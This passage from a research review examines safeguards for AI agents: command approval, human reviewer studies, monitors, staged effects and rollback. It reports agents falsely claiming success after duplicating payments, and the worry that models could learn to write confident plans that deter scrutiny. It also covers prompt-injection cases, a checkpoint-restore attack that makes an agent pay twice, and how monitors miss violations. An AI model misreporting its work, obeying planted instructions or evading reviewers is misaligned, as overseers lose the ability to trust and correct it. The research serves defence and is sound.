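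Caper covers only shell commands and leaves direct file edits to the agent's other controls, on the grounds that the change is visible in the edit itself. If an edit adds harmful code, Caper can observe the effect when a later command runs that code, but an edit that overwrites an important setting causes harm immediately.

### Time and money

Most of Caper's delay comes from the approver, which took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, about the same as without the report. The snapshot and tracing added about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command, and a block added about 1.5 seconds. With about ten commands per SABER task, the delay totals roughly 40 seconds. Model fees rose from 0.6 cents per task with no check to 1.9 cents, and the approver accounted for nearly all of the increase. An hour-long command still runs only once, but the agent has to wait for the decision afterwards.

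Restoring a snapshot can also lose work in progress. Caper's snapshots contain files but not running programs, so a test server that the agent started earlier would stop after an action is blocked. *Planarian* (2026) describes snapshots that include running programs and can be taken while the model works on its next step, so they add less delay.

### Which parts of the refund batch could be staged

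Changes to the shop's own database would be the easiest to stage. EffectMatch, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, runs an update inside an open transaction, lists every resulting change and commits only if the list matches what the application approved. In their example, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and a rule inside the database automatically adds a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch finds the extra change and reverses both. On simple tasks the check added about a millisecond, but it locks the affected tables until the update is committed or reversed. The lock would be tolerable during an automatic check but not while a batch waits for an employee to review it after lunch.

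This comparison would catch the shop's mistake only if the approved list did not come from the agent's query. If an employee had listed the 40 overcharged customers, an update that marked 400 orders as "refund pending" would not match. If the list came from the faulty query, the list and the update would cover the same 400 customers, and the update would pass.

The refund script is harder to stage because it needs replies from the payment service. With the network off, its first request would fail and the script might stop, so the report would show only one failed connection. A recording proxy that accepted every request could let the script finish and show 400 refunds totalling 12,000 pounds. But the script might save the proxy's placeholder confirmation numbers in the shop's records, so the shop would have to discard that run's changes. If a reviewer approved the batch, the shop would then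 have to send the recorded requests instead of running the script again.

If the payment service accepts draft refunds, the shop can stage them there instead. If the service issues refunds immediately, Zhang and colleagues' system can only restrict the requests beforehand and check the result afterwards.

The emails need no reply, so the shop can hold them until someone has checked the whole task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this with an "effect outbox", which holds messages and other outside calls, then releases or drops them. In 45 risky workflows, the system stopped every forbidden effect before release. Checks modelled on existing defenses stopped 14, though Chen and colleagues adapted those checks themselves.

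## Controlled studies of human reviewers

Automatic checks are poor at detecting whether the user wanted an action's effects, so developers and lawmakers often leave that judgment to a person. Researchers have begun to run experiments that measure how well people make this judgment.

### What the law expects of a reviewer

Under the current text of the EU's AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, "disregard, override or reverse the output", and stop the system in a safe state. They are also expected to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much.

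The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU product law already regulates. A system already on the market by then must comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agent that issues refunds for an online shop would probably not count as high-risk.

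*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents, and that agents can act too fast for a person to follow. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed, so a reviewer can override them only by withholding approval before they run.

Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can.

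### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of 1,053 professional testers, whom it paid through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

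Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked six that auto mode had allowed. With so many testers, the margin of error for the human figure is only about two percentage points, so the main doubts are about the study's design.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue accounts for few of the misses. If the rate had stayed at 17%, 179 testers would have stopped the command instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it. The decline may also have another cause. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

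The artificial setting probably made the testers more willing to approve commands. They were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a folder was deleted, and some may have reasoned that a test environment held nothing worth protecting. But knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. The study cannot separate these influences, so a company cannot use its 13.6% figure to predict how often its own developers would stop a command that threatens a live customer database.

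The choice of commands favored the automatic reviewer, because their danger was clear from the text, and auto mode does best on such commands. It did much worse on Ji and colleagues' vague requests, where the danger depended on what the user had meant. Testers in an unfamiliar environment also lack a real user's advantage over a model, which is knowing what they intended, such as which job to cancel. Anthropic gave no false-block rates for this study, so it is unclear how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode would have blocked.

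Anthropic had an interest in the result because it makes auto mode. It published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most individual users. A slightly favorable choice of commands could not explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but the gap in ordinary work could be much smaller.

### Errors that look like success

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem with earlier automation, an "irony of automation" that Mitchell and colleagues apply to agents. The more an automated system does, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. In a 2010 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked automation bias to complacency, the drop in monitoring that comes with a reliable machine, and explained both in terms of attention.

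If reviewers missed errors only through inattention, those who spend several minutes on a review should catch most of them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python each worked on six tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made an obvious error that failed the supplied tests in two, and made a "silent" error that passed them in the other two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

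Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent errors (39%). They rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), so confidence was almost no guide to whether the code was correct. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the error and 3.5 when they missed it.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time would have gone into the repair. Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If Bainbridge's argument holds for programmers, using agents may erode the programming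 skill needed to review the agents' work without providing a substitute.

Feedback may help too. Participants did two rounds of three tasks and saw how their first-round solutions had done before starting the second. The share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice could explain some of the increase. Seeing an obvious failure had at most a brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Eleven cases are too few to show how fast any effect fades.

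Both this study and Anthropic's measured whether people accept faulty work, but a programmer with finished code can run it and try unusual inputs. Someone facing a permission prompt usually has a line or two of text to go on and other work to return to.

### Showing the reviewer what the agent did

One remedy is to show reviewers more information. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses websites and runs code, and that displays its plan, each action and screenshots.

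In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Half of those participants noticed the estimate, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Many participants complained that the record of the agent's steps was long and repetitive.

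The second study compared three kinds of summary of the agent's work. People recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with an annotated text and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, though each kind was tested on different tasks. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this, because a plan like the shop's, to find the affected customers, refund them and tell them, can look sensible even when one step contains a mistake.

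For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the checklist. The interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the relevant screenshot or text. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with this interface and four with the original one.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
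| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants recognized 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one helped them catch errors sooner but did not help them catch more. With so few participants, even the time saving is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect. The interval for the rise in participants' confidence barely excludes that possibility.

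The false confidence may have come partly from the green check marks that participants saw beside requirements. The researchers placed a mark by hand wherever the agent reported meeting a requirement, even if the report was wrong. In the shop's case, "include only customers charged twice for the same order" would also get a green mark, because the agent would report that its query does this.

### Permitted steps in a forbidden task

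Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, designed an approval screen that does not rely on the agent's account. In their main example, a cumulative violation, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the company's external auditor "summary totals only". An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks for permission to send to the auditor.

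Nothing in that request is suspicious, since the agent is allowed to use the email tool, the user has approved the recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Sending the file would break the user's restriction, but this is clear only from the file's history. By contrast, Hossain and colleagues call a payment to a prohibited recipient a local violation, because it can be recognized from the request alone.

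Their system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, records what each tool actually did. Whenever the agent writes a file, the file inherits the history of everything the agent read to produce it:

```
history(new file)  ⊇  history(input 1) ∪ history(input 2) ∪ ... ∪ history(input k)
```

This rule is conservative, since the agent may have read an input without copying anything from it. It also cannot settle the invoice case alone, because a correct file of totals would come from the same raw rows. A monitor therefore checks how the agent made the file against the user's restriction. It classifies the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the record is incomplete.

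The approval screen quotes the user's restriction and names the tool, file and recipient. One statement just above the buttons gives the combined effect: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records behind that statement. The reviewer still has to decide whether the action violates the restriction, because the screen does not label it a violation.

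Hossain and colleagues tested the screen with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The same, with the call's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
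| The same, with the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The Ledger contains the same facts as the full log, so comparing the two measures only the benefit of organizing them. After adjustment for differences between the tasks, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the Ledger, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so organizing the facts may not have helped. When violations depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either interface.

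With the Ledger, reviewers approved fewer harmless requests as well as fewer harmful ones, which suggests that some of the improvement came from a greater readiness to refuse. Suppose a reviewer with these error rates handled 10,000 requests, of which 10 were harmful. With the plain prompt, the reviewer would stop four or five of the harmful requests and about 830 harmless ones, in about 45 hours. With the Ledger, the reviewer would stop seven or eight harmful requests and about 1,400 harmless ones, in about 92 hours.

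Real reviewers would probably behave differently, because half the requests in the study were harmful. Someone who sees one harmful request in a thousand has less reason to expect another and may approve more requests of every kind. This could help explain why volunteers with the plain prompt refused 45% of harmful requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The volunteers also had nothing to do but review. They were unpaid and recruited through social media, so professional reviewers might do better or worse.

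### What the Ledger's monitor missed

The volunteers saw correct statements about each action's effects. In real use, the monitor would have to infer these effects, and a reviewer might trust a wrong statement more than a plain prompt. Hossain and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Manzey on this risk and propose a follow-up study that deliberately shows people wrong summaries.

In a separate test on scripted cases, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and classed six as unknown. Among 120 harmless cases, it raised five false alerts and classed two as unknown. It caught 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. Its detection rate for cumulative violations fell to 60% without the links between files and to 20% without any memory of earlier steps.

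The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. When it blocked every violation and every unknown, two small language models caused harm in six and seven of 120 attacked runs, down from 52 and 58 without the monitor. Each model also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. The models had eight billion parameters each, probably far fewer than the leading agents of 2026, so the rates without the monitor are weak evidence of how often a current agent would obey such an attack.

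These results assume a complete record. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of it, the monitor caught 64% of cumulative violations, and completion of harmless tasks fell to 77% because it blocked unknown actions. The researchers suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with a note of what is missing, instead of blocking them all.

In the shop's case, a Ledger could show that the 400 names came from a query for customers with two payments in one month. An employee who also saw the original instruction to refund people charged twice might notice that the query didn't match it. The monitor would detect the mismatch only if somebody had written the condition "for the same order" into the policy.

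### How many requests a person can review

Better approval screens take more of the reviewer's time, so a developer also has to choose which actions deserve it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this choice in a simulation. An automatic guard gives each proposed action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action depends on *n*, the number of reviews so far, and *C*, the number the reviewer can handle before tiring:

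```
r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, n − C))
```

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, stops 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th and stops 20% from the 65th onward. Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents and varied the guard's threshold:

| Capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
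|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, reviewing every request was less safe than reviewing about two thirds of them, because routine requests used up attention that the reviewer later needed for dangerous ones. Under the model, an attacker could also gain by tiring the reviewer out, so it can be safer not to send routine requests to people.

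The formula leads to a simple rule for a reviewer who has begun to tire. One more review lowers the reviewer's reliability by 0.02 for each dangerous action that arrives before reliability reaches its floor. If *d* such actions are on the way, and the extra action is dangerous with probability *p*, reviewing it is worthwhile only if:

```
p · r > 0.02 · d
```

For example, if reliability is 0.6 and five dangerous actions are still to come, the extra action should go to the reviewer only if its chance of being dangerous is above one in six. If people tired a tenth as fast, the threshold would be one in 60, and it could be best to review nearly everything. The case for reviewing less therefore depends on how fast people tire, which Turan assumed instead of measuring. Anthropic's two rates, 17% and 5%, suggest a decline but do not show how it progresses, and they contradict the assumption that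 a fresh reviewer is perfect.

The best shares to review, 64% to 72%, also reflect Turan's choice of actions. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions, about two thirds, as needing approval or blocking. Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work, so the best share to review there would probably be far lower.

Those labels are open to dispute. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the three agreed only moderately about which actions were safe. The cautious reviewer accepted 45 actions and the pragmatic one accepted 87. Turan treats their disagreement as a substitute for disagreement among people, which the simulation did not test.

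### Whether models should replace routine approval

Anthropic argues that a model should take over routine approvals. Developers can face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, each requiring a security decision and often arriving in the middle of other work, and users approve nearly all of them. In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode's block rate did not change with session length, and it stopped 137 of the 143 commands that people stopped. Cat Wu of Anthropic had already told Willison that for the main risks, such as prompt injection and data leaks, the danger with auto mode is "far lower than the average human reviewer".

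The argument for automatic checks is stronger because many developers who tire of prompts avoid them, for example by allowing whole classes of commands in advance. Without an automatic check, these developers may have no check at all. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to a wider trend of developers judging agents by speed and completed tasks while giving little thought to the reviewer. They argue that a person who approves prompts all day loses the attention and skill that reviewing requires, so "oversight degrades the overseer". Developers should change these conditions if people fail under them.

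They also describe how poor reviewing could make agents worse. Companies count people's approvals as a sign of success when they evaluate agents, and may use them in training. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads well, and training rewards that approval, later models may learn to write confident, simplified plans that discourage a closer look. Replacing the reviewer would not necessarily prevent this if the replacement had itself learned from people's ratings.

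Under the proposed remedies, software can ask reviewers to record their own judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation, or show related changes together instead of one at a time. Employers can limit the length of review sessions, rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and appoint reviewers who gain nothing from an approval. Several of these measures work even when reviewers don't realize they are tired.

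Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks permission to act. The second is that better explanations would help. They agree, but point out that reading explanations takes the same scarce attention and that explanations can create misplaced trust, as happened with Grunde-McLaughlin's interface. The third is that well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that training on users' preferences can reward agreeable answers over correct ones.

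Their case draws on studies of other kinds of automation and on early reports from AI users, but they do not test the remedies on people who supervise agents. They acknowledge that users may dislike software that makes them think harder, and that monitoring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

The two sides agree on much of the practical design. Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues want automatic checks to handle whatever needs no judgment, and want people to answer fewer requests. They disagree about the requests that remain. Anthropic expects people to do well with a small number of important decisions. By Bainbridge's argument, people will do badly unless someone maintains their skill, because the remaining decisions are rare and difficult and the people making them have had little practice.

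The experiments do not settle how well people can review an AI system's actions. Anthropic compared its model with people who answered ordinary permission prompts, and in Hossain and colleagues' study the plainest prompt produced the worst decisions. A fairer test, which none of these studies ran, would give people the user's instruction, the exact action and a reliable account of its effects, and would ask them only about requests that an automatic check could not resolve.

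A company could run part of such a test on its own staff. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers notice them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. The shop could occasionally show an employee a harmless imitation of a bad refund batch. Unlike Anthropic's testers, the employee would then be judging familiar work with something at stake. Measuring one person's miss rate would take many such trials, since someone who missed 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. But if the shop planted errors that often, the employee would start to expect them and might review more carefully than usual.

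## Experiments on rollback and recovery

In the approval studies, people judged an action before it took effect. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that the agent should act first, and the user should then inspect the result and undo it if necessary. They think people find a result easier to judge than a proposed command. Acting first is acceptable only if the user can undo the action or the possible damage is limited. For example, a user might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address, but refuse to give it access to a bank account.

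### How GoEX prepares an undo

GoEX, the software that accompanies the paper, has two ways to undo a change to a database. It can hold the transaction open until the user accepts the result. The database then guarantees the undo, but other users may have to wait. It can also commit the change at once and have a language model write a command that reverses it. Because that command may be wrong, GoEX first tries the change and its reversal on a miniature database, which the model also writes. If the miniature leaves out a rule of the real database, such as one that sends a notification whenever an invoice is paid, the trial will not show that rule's effects.

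For an outside service such as Slack, the model writes a request to undo the action, and GoEX records whether that request worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new kind of request. Developers who need a guarantee can write the pairs of actions and reversals themselves and restrict the agent to those.

A sent email cannot be undone, so GoEX tries to limit the damage by releasing credentials only for services that the user's prompt mentions. This would not prevent the mistake in the paper's example, where a user asks the agent to email the boss and it sends a sensitive email to someone else, because the agent needs access to email for the correct action too.

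Patil and colleagues presented a design and did not measure how well people judge results or how often the undo works. Later studies only modestly support the idea that results are easy to judge. Programmers who could run an agent's finished code still missed most of its silent errors, and people judging finished answers caught only about half of the wrong ones. Patil and colleagues also concede that some work, such as an audit report, may call for checking the process instead of the result.

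### Which tools have an undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five classes by what recovery would require. The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act alone | 333 (62.1%) |
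| R1, restorable | Restoring the exact earlier state | Act, then notify the user | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation exists | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

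Exact restoration has three requirements. First, a full record of the earlier state must exist. Second, whoever is acting must be able to write that state back without another person's help. Third, outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first requirement.

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are in R4 and 31 (15%) are in R1. If these labels are right, acting first and undoing later suits few of these tools. It may suit a larger share of actions, because agents probably use file editors far more often than most other tools. A developer can also move some actions into R1 by saving the earlier state before each call, if the other two requirements hold.

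The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The review was not independent, since Sufi co-wrote the paper and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed.

Sufi's ratings and the draft labels agree fairly well on which tools are harmless and which are irreversible, but not on which actions a user could undo. The ratings matched 58 of 68 labels in R0 and R4, but only 17 of 80 in R1, R2 and R3. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable in the draft, Sufi left one in that class. One reason for the disagreement is that the draft labels don't account for incidental notifications. If a change to a shared document automatically emails the team, restoring the document does not recall the email.

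Whether a single tool's action can be undone can also depend on the circumstances. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

### Approvals in recorded runs

Sorting actions by reversibility might reduce the number of approval requests, since reversible actions could run unattended. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, comparing their reversibility-based rule with a simpler one that asks for approval before any action that changes data. Their rule also treats a call that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. This resembles Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file.

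On 1,209 harmless runs, the reversibility rule would have triggered 1,904 approval requests and the simpler rule 1,895, so using reversibility would not have reduced the number. Saving copies of files before the agent added to them would have removed only one request, because few actions met the conditions for exact restoration.

The reversibility rule did catch more attacks. Waghmare and Sufi could identify the responsible action in 29 of the 47 successful attacks. Under the reversibility rule, the system would have asked about all 29 actions, compared with 18 under the simpler rule. The reversibility rule caught the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. A web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. When Waghmare and Sufi treated such visits as ordinary reading, the reversibility rule also caught 18. The improvement therefore comes from tracking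 where data might go rather than from knowing what the user can undo.

### When a colleague has changed the file

Undo becomes harder when someone else has worked on the same data since the agent's action. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's edit and then a colleague's edit change a text file, and tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The results were the same for all four versions of the file they used:

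| Method | No later edit | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved file | Original restored | Colleague's work erased | Colleague's work erased |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Original restored | No change, left for a person | No change, left for a person |
| Merge the versions | Original restored | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept | No change, left for a person |

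The merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version to separate the agent's changes from later ones. It can then undo the agent's changes and keep the later ones, unless the two overlap.

Git, which records successive versions of code, had a similar problem. The usual way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) is to move the history back by one step. If a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, this removed the colleague's commit from the current history and kept the agent's, though the colleague's file was still on disk.

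In a database test, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action by deleting the table also erased the colleague's row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that only compared the states before and after would have counted the undo as a success. Recovery tests therefore have to check both whether the agent's mistake is gone and whether other people's later work survives.

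A safer undo restores the old value only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote. For example, if an agent wrongly added store credit and the customer has since spent some of it, the balance no longer matches, so the undo doesn't change it. This protects the record of the later purchase, but a person still has to correct the mistake.

These tests used a few prepared files and databases, so they show that the problem exists but not how often it occurs. The edits also happened one after another, whereas in real use a colleague could save a change after the software checks the file but before it restores it.

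### Payments repeated after a restore

Many agent programs let a user or the software return the agent to an earlier checkpoint. This brings back the output commit problem. The agent also forgets what it has done since the checkpoint, so it may write a different request the second time.

Zheng and colleagues describe an attack that exploits checkpoint recovery to make an agent pay twice. A user asks an agent to pay Bob 500 dollars. The agent generates a reference number and makes the payment, then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from just before the payment, so the agent pays again with a new reference number. The bank accepts this as a separate payment, and Bob receives 1,000 dollars.

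One experiment tested whether an agent would pay twice after a restore. It used a simulated bank and Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one. The experiment had few runs and used only one model, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

A restore can also allow someone to reuse a human approval. In a second attack, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token as proof. After the deletion, a dishonest employee restores the agent to its state just after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. The agent still has the token and no memory of using it. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only that the token was genuine. A server that kept a list of used tokens rejected them.

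Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks, which are software packages for building agents. None guaranteed that a tool call takes effect exactly once, and users of all 12 had reported problems such as repeated calls or effects left behind after a rewind.

Their proposed remedy, ACRFence, keeps a record of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint, so that a restore does not erase it. When a restored agent proposes an action, a language model compares it with the record:

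1. If the action has the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded reply without running the action again.
2. If the purpose differs, for example because the payment has a new recipient, ACRFence blocks the action until someone explicitly chooses to start a new line of work.
3. If the action would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence warns the agent beforehand.

The model compares details that reflect an action's purpose, such as the amount and recipient, and ignores those that normally change between attempts, such as reference numbers and times. Zheng and colleagues did not build or test ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge an action or be deceived. For example, it could mistake a legitimate second refund for a repeat of the first. If the shop overcharged a customer by 30 pounds on each of two orders, it owes two refunds of 30 pounds, but comparing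 only the amount and recipient would suppress the second. The record should therefore include the number of the disputed payment.

### Retrying after a lost confirmation

An agent can also repeat an action without a restore if the action succeeds but its confirmation is lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents recover from this fault. It ran each task twice, once normally and once with the fault but under otherwise identical conditions, to distinguish agents that failed to recover from agents that could not do the task at all.

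Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. When software simply retried after any error, 53.3% of runs produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge.

Newer models did no better. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79.2% of normal runs, but with simple retries they recovered from only 21.5% of the faults. Attaching idempotency keys to their requests raised the recovery rate to only 33.2%, because most services ignored the keys. When Sah and colleagues changed every service to honor them, it rose to 97.2% and the duplicates disappeared.

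Recovery also depended on when the fault occurred. Simple retries recovered 78.4% of the time when the fault came before the service had changed anything, but they failed in all four tasks where it interrupted a change with several parts. The agents' keys did not help in those tasks. Checking the service's state before retrying solved one of the four, a cloud deployment. In the other three, the agent either could not see the half-finished change or had no permitted way to repair it.

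Despite its name, UndoBench tests safe retrying rather than the reversal of wrong actions. Sah and colleagues left out restoring checkpoints because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote payment service, and they left out compensation because their tools had no reverse actions.

Li instructed leading models to perform each action exactly once. When the confirmation of an action was lost, the models duplicated the action only 0.5% of the time, because they checked whether it had gone through before retrying. They duplicated it in 56% of cases when the first request was still on its way, because the check found nothing.

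Agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an effect. This is a problem for GoEX, where the user looks at the result of an action and decides whether to undo it. A user who relies on the agent's report will usually see no reason to undo the duplicate.

### Restoring the agent along with its files

Some systems use rollback to help an agent out of a dead end. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one that saves the agent's context and the files in its project folder at every step. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The software restores the context and files from that checkpoint, adds the note to the context, and lets the agent continue.

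In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and then generate a catalog of image files, including six damaged files that it had to leave unchanged. The agent repaired the library but ran the catalog program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files. Without rollback, the agent tried to recreate them and got their contents wrong. With AgentRewind, it returned to the moment before it ran the program, which restored the original files and kept the repairs, and then reran the program with the right setting.

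GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of 82 engineering tasks when it could only continue and 87.8% with AgentRewind. Zhuang and colleagues designed this test themselves, using tasks in which one step can spoil a later one. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, where the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. Starting over with notes from earlier attempts did worse than continuing on that benchmark, at 70.8%.

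In the most direct test, Zhuang and colleagues duplicated each of 50 failed runs and gave both copies the same prompt to try a different approach. The agent completed 15 of the 50 tasks with AgentRewind and 4 without it.

They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note from the earlier attempt | 51.2% |
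| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| No rollback | 62.2% |

Restoring the agent's context without its files was worse than no rollback. The agent then remembers the files as they were earlier, while the changes from the abandoned attempt remain on disk. The same mismatch causes the repeated payments, because rollback restores the agent's memory but not the bank's records.

AgentRewind can't prevent that kind of mismatch outside the project folder, because it can't undo network requests or calls to other services. It reads the results of calls made before the chosen checkpoint from a log instead of repeating them. The effects of calls made after the checkpoint remain, and the agent may repeat those calls unless its note mentions them.

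The agent also had help noticing its mistakes. Each time it submitted its work, a hidden program identified the first requirement it had not met. In ordinary work an agent often has no such signal, and rollback can't help if the agent doesn't request it.

### Undoing failed repairs to cloud systems

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, applied rollback to agents that repair faults in cloud services. Such an agent works on a live system that is already failing, and a wrong repair can make the fault worse. STRATUS therefore measures how serious the fault is before and after each attempted repair:

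```
severity = w1 · (active alerts)
         + w2 · (violations of promised service levels)
         + w3 · (machines out of action)

keep the repair if   severity after ≤ severity before
otherwise            undo it and try another
```

An attempt can include up to 20 commands. STRATUS refuses commands that it cannot reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup folder instead of deleting it.

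Chen and colleagues prove that severity is never higher at the end of an attempt than at the start. The proof assumes that undo always restores the exact earlier state and that only one agent changes the system at a time. They acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult in practice, particularly when a repair affects systems outside the cloud platform. Because of the second assumption, the proof does not cover cases where someone else changes the system before the agent undoes its own change.

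The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, the severity rises from 15 to 30 before STRATUS undoes the repair and returns it to 15. Other agents see only the severity before and after the attempt, but customers may have noticed the increase. The formula also omits some kinds of harm, so a repair that deleted customer records could pass if it triggered no alert.

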